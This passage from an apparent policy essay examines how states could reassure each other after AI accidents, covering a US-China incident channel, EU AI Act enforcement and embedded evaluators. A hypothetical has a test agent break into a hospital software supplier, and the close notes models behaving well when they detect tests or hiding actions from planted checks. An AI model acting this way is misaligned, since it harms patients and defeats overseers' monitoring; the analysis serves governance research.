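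Space law provides an encouraging but easy case. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. A 1972 treaty makes the country that launches an object liable for damage it causes on the ground, even if the country was not careless. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981 to settle. As with the SARS escapes, the state responsible had little to lose, and a denial would have convinced nobody.

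A cap may leave victims to bear losses above it, and developers may take less care if they expect lenient treatment. Applying the cap only to accidents that a developer reports promptly and did not cause by knowingly ignoring safeguards would reduce the second problem but not the first.

### The channel between the United States and China

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed in Washington to set up the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while the Chinese statement said "in November".

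It is unclear whether that exchange took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave its date as 27 November. Earlier that month Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing models and set up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi also called for closer communication on AI safety risks when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November.

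But in December, The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, said the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism was unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Neither government seems to have announced that the 27 November session went ahead. The two sides may have met without publicity, since China disclosed the first session at a routine commerce ministry briefing.

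EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that official statements also do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

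Chinese negotiators seem aware of these gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the talks. Its article on Wallstreetcn, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, says the two sides need to settle which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report.

Defining an incident will be difficult. A definition based on harm would leave out cases like the Medicare intrusion, which did little damage but was an important warning. If the definition covered every case of an agent exceeding its instructions, it could produce hundreds of alerts a year, and the serious ones might be missed. As a compromise, states could call each other immediately when an agent harms people or enters a government system, and share a monthly list of the other cases.

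Agreeing to a channel also doesn't ensure that anyone will answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China had declined a call between the two defence ministers. The two militaries now talk more. They met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai two weeks later to discuss unsafe encounters. But their memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Ships and aircraft are much easier to define than AI incidents, so a detailed AI agreement within months would be surprising.

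Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports Bessent's statement that the two leaders also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement, and neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. For now, each side has only the other's word that it will comply.

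In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggests a more useful next subject for China-US talks on AI, namely what developers must do before they release a system. Shared duties could form part of a baseline, but they would also need to cover internal testing, because the Medicare agent did its damage before any release.

### Other arrangements in late 2026

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents. But the rules mainly concern models on the European market, so a company might argue that they do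 not cover an agent it has only tested internally.

Illinois has a law requiring audits of frontier AI developers. Any findings that become public could help foreign governments, but the Constitution bars US states from making treaties and requires Congress's consent for lesser agreements with foreign powers. This also limits a proposal by California state senator Jerry McNerney, who told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could move first in building trust with China.

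On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but has no legal force. Anthropic also committed in September to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. These evaluators could examine unreleased models, which most other arrangements would miss. How much they reassure other states will depend on who chooses them and who may read their findings.

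National AI institutes also test models together. Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of these institutes in November 2024, without China. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean specialists tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method affected the results. The American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before the companies released them that year.

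| Arrangement | Requirements it meets, at least partly | Foreign governments it could reassure |
|---|---|---|
| US-China channel and dialogue | Reciprocity; the first step of an investigation procedure | The United States and China, if the channel works |
| EU powers to evaluate models | Baseline; tests of practice; accepted assessors; investigation procedure; protection of secrets | EU members, about American and Chinese models on their market |
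| Illinois audit law | Baseline; possibly tests of practice | None directly |
| White House accord | Baseline | None directly |
| Embedded evaluators | Tests of practice; coverage of unreleased models | Those that trust the evaluators and can see their findings |
| Joint testing by national institutes | Tests of practice; accepted assessors | Participating governments, mostly US allies |

None of these arrangements clearly requires companies to deposit tamper-evident logs with an outside body, and none makes it less damaging for a state to admit an accident. Most of them help governments that already trust one another. China and the United States need assurance most, but the only arrangement in the table designed for them is a channel that may not yet work.

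### An AI agent disrupts hospitals

The Straits Times reports that Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about the possibility of AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He wrote that it was unclear how either government would then assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". A hypothetical case shows how the nine requirements could help.

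A company in state A is testing an AI agent and asks it to study how hospitals schedule operations. The agent breaks into a software supplier that serves 40 hospitals in state B, a rival, and changes a setting that locks staff out of patient records. The hospitals cancel operations and turn ambulances away. Two patients die, and the company has not noticed what its agent did.

| Day | Without prior arrangements | With the nine requirements in place |
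|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hospitals suspect criminals. B's cyber agency begins to trace the intrusion | B also sends the times and network addresses to a duty officer in A |
| 2–3 | B traces the traffic to a data centre in A | A orders its developers to freeze their logs and search them. The company finds the run, stops similar agents and tells B which setting to reverse |
| 4–7 | A's officials truthfully reply that they know nothing. B thinks they are lying, and its newspapers report an attack | A announces that the agent came from one of its companies. Assessors from the agreed list arrive |
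| 8–14 | The company finds the run and consults its lawyers. B blocks A's AI services | The assessors compare the logs with the deposited hashes and rerun the task |
| 15–21 | The company tells A's government, which debates whether to admit the accident | Both governments receive interim findings |
| 22–30 | A calls it an accident and publishes a summary. B asks for the logs, but the company refuses, citing trade secrets | The assessors publish a preliminary report without the trade secrets. A makes a first compensation payment |

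The earliest benefit is medical, because the hospitals recover their records sooner. Each day also matters politically, because in the first version the honest answer A's officials give on day 4 looks like a lie by day 22.

The preserved logs then help B judge A's intentions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that B's officials initially think there is a 40% chance that A ordered the attack. Logs that A produces after the accusation would probably look innocent either way. If the chance of innocent-looking logs is 90% after an accident and 80% after an attack, seeing them lowers the officials' estimate only to 37%. If A's developers had to deposit hashes of the logs before anyone made an accusation, A would have had to prepare any false record in advance. If that reduces the chance of innocent-looking logs after an attack to 20%, the estimate falls to 13%. The estimate falls further in the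 second case only because the record is harder to fake.

Rerunning the task provides separate evidence. If the agent broke into a simulated hospital supplier in six of 200 runs, this would show that it can cause such an incident without any instruction to attack. No break-ins would be harder to interpret, because an agent that breaks in once every 200 runs on average would still produce none in more than a third of 200-run tests.

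If the states had only a channel, B could make the call on day 1. But unless A's law let officials order developers to preserve and search their logs, the duty officer might have nothing to report for weeks. Events would then unfold much as they did in the first version.

Assurance could fail even with all the requirements in place. If A's intelligence service had run the agent on its own computers, the developers would find nothing in their logs, and B would remain as suspicious as before. A criminal might also have downloaded a published model and run it on rented servers in a third country. B's politicians could still use the two deaths against A after an honest investigation, especially if relations were already poor.

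### Objections and replies

Governments have good reason to fear that inspectors will spy. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. A rival that stole an AI model could use it at once. The best response is to give assessors only what they need. To investigate an accident, they need the AI agent's logs, its instructions and a way to run it, but not a copy of the model or the details of its training. A company could search assessors on the way out and still let them do their work.

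That reply is less convincing when the agent's training caused the accident. Assessors might then report that they could not explain the agent's behaviour without information the company withheld. B would at least know exactly what A had refused to show, which is more than other governments knew about many of the records in Wuhan.

A related fear is that safety checks will slow one country while its rival pulls ahead. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that such leads do not last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Short-lived leads weaken the case for giving up safety to gain a few months, but they also give companies a reason to guard any method that might restore their lead. Reciprocal checks would address the fear more directly, because both sides would bear similar burdens.

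False reassurance is another danger. In Wuhan, the joint team's "extremely unlikely" rating gave Chinese officials a reason to refuse the laboratory audits that could have tested it. An AI assessment that gave a company a general pass could cause the same problem. The smallpox inspectors do better by listing specific faults and how urgently the laboratory should fix them. AI assessors could do the same and state which agents, logs and sites they did not examine. Politicians might still quote only the favourable parts, but critics could point to the omissions.

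Finally, new models could make test results out of date within months. An AI company may release several models in a year, much faster than a laboratory's ventilation changes. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, has warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits they set, according to The Free Press Journal.

Testing the company as well as the model would help, because a company's staff, logging and emergency contacts change less often than its models do. Assessors can make an agent misbehave on purpose and measure whether the staff notice. A model cannot distort that result by behaving well when it detects a test, because the assessors cause the misbehaviour. But a more capable agent might hide its actions in ways the planted cases do not imitate. Assessors would therefore need to repeat the exercise with harder cases whenever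 a company gives a new model access to outside computers, rather than wait for a visit scheduled every two years.
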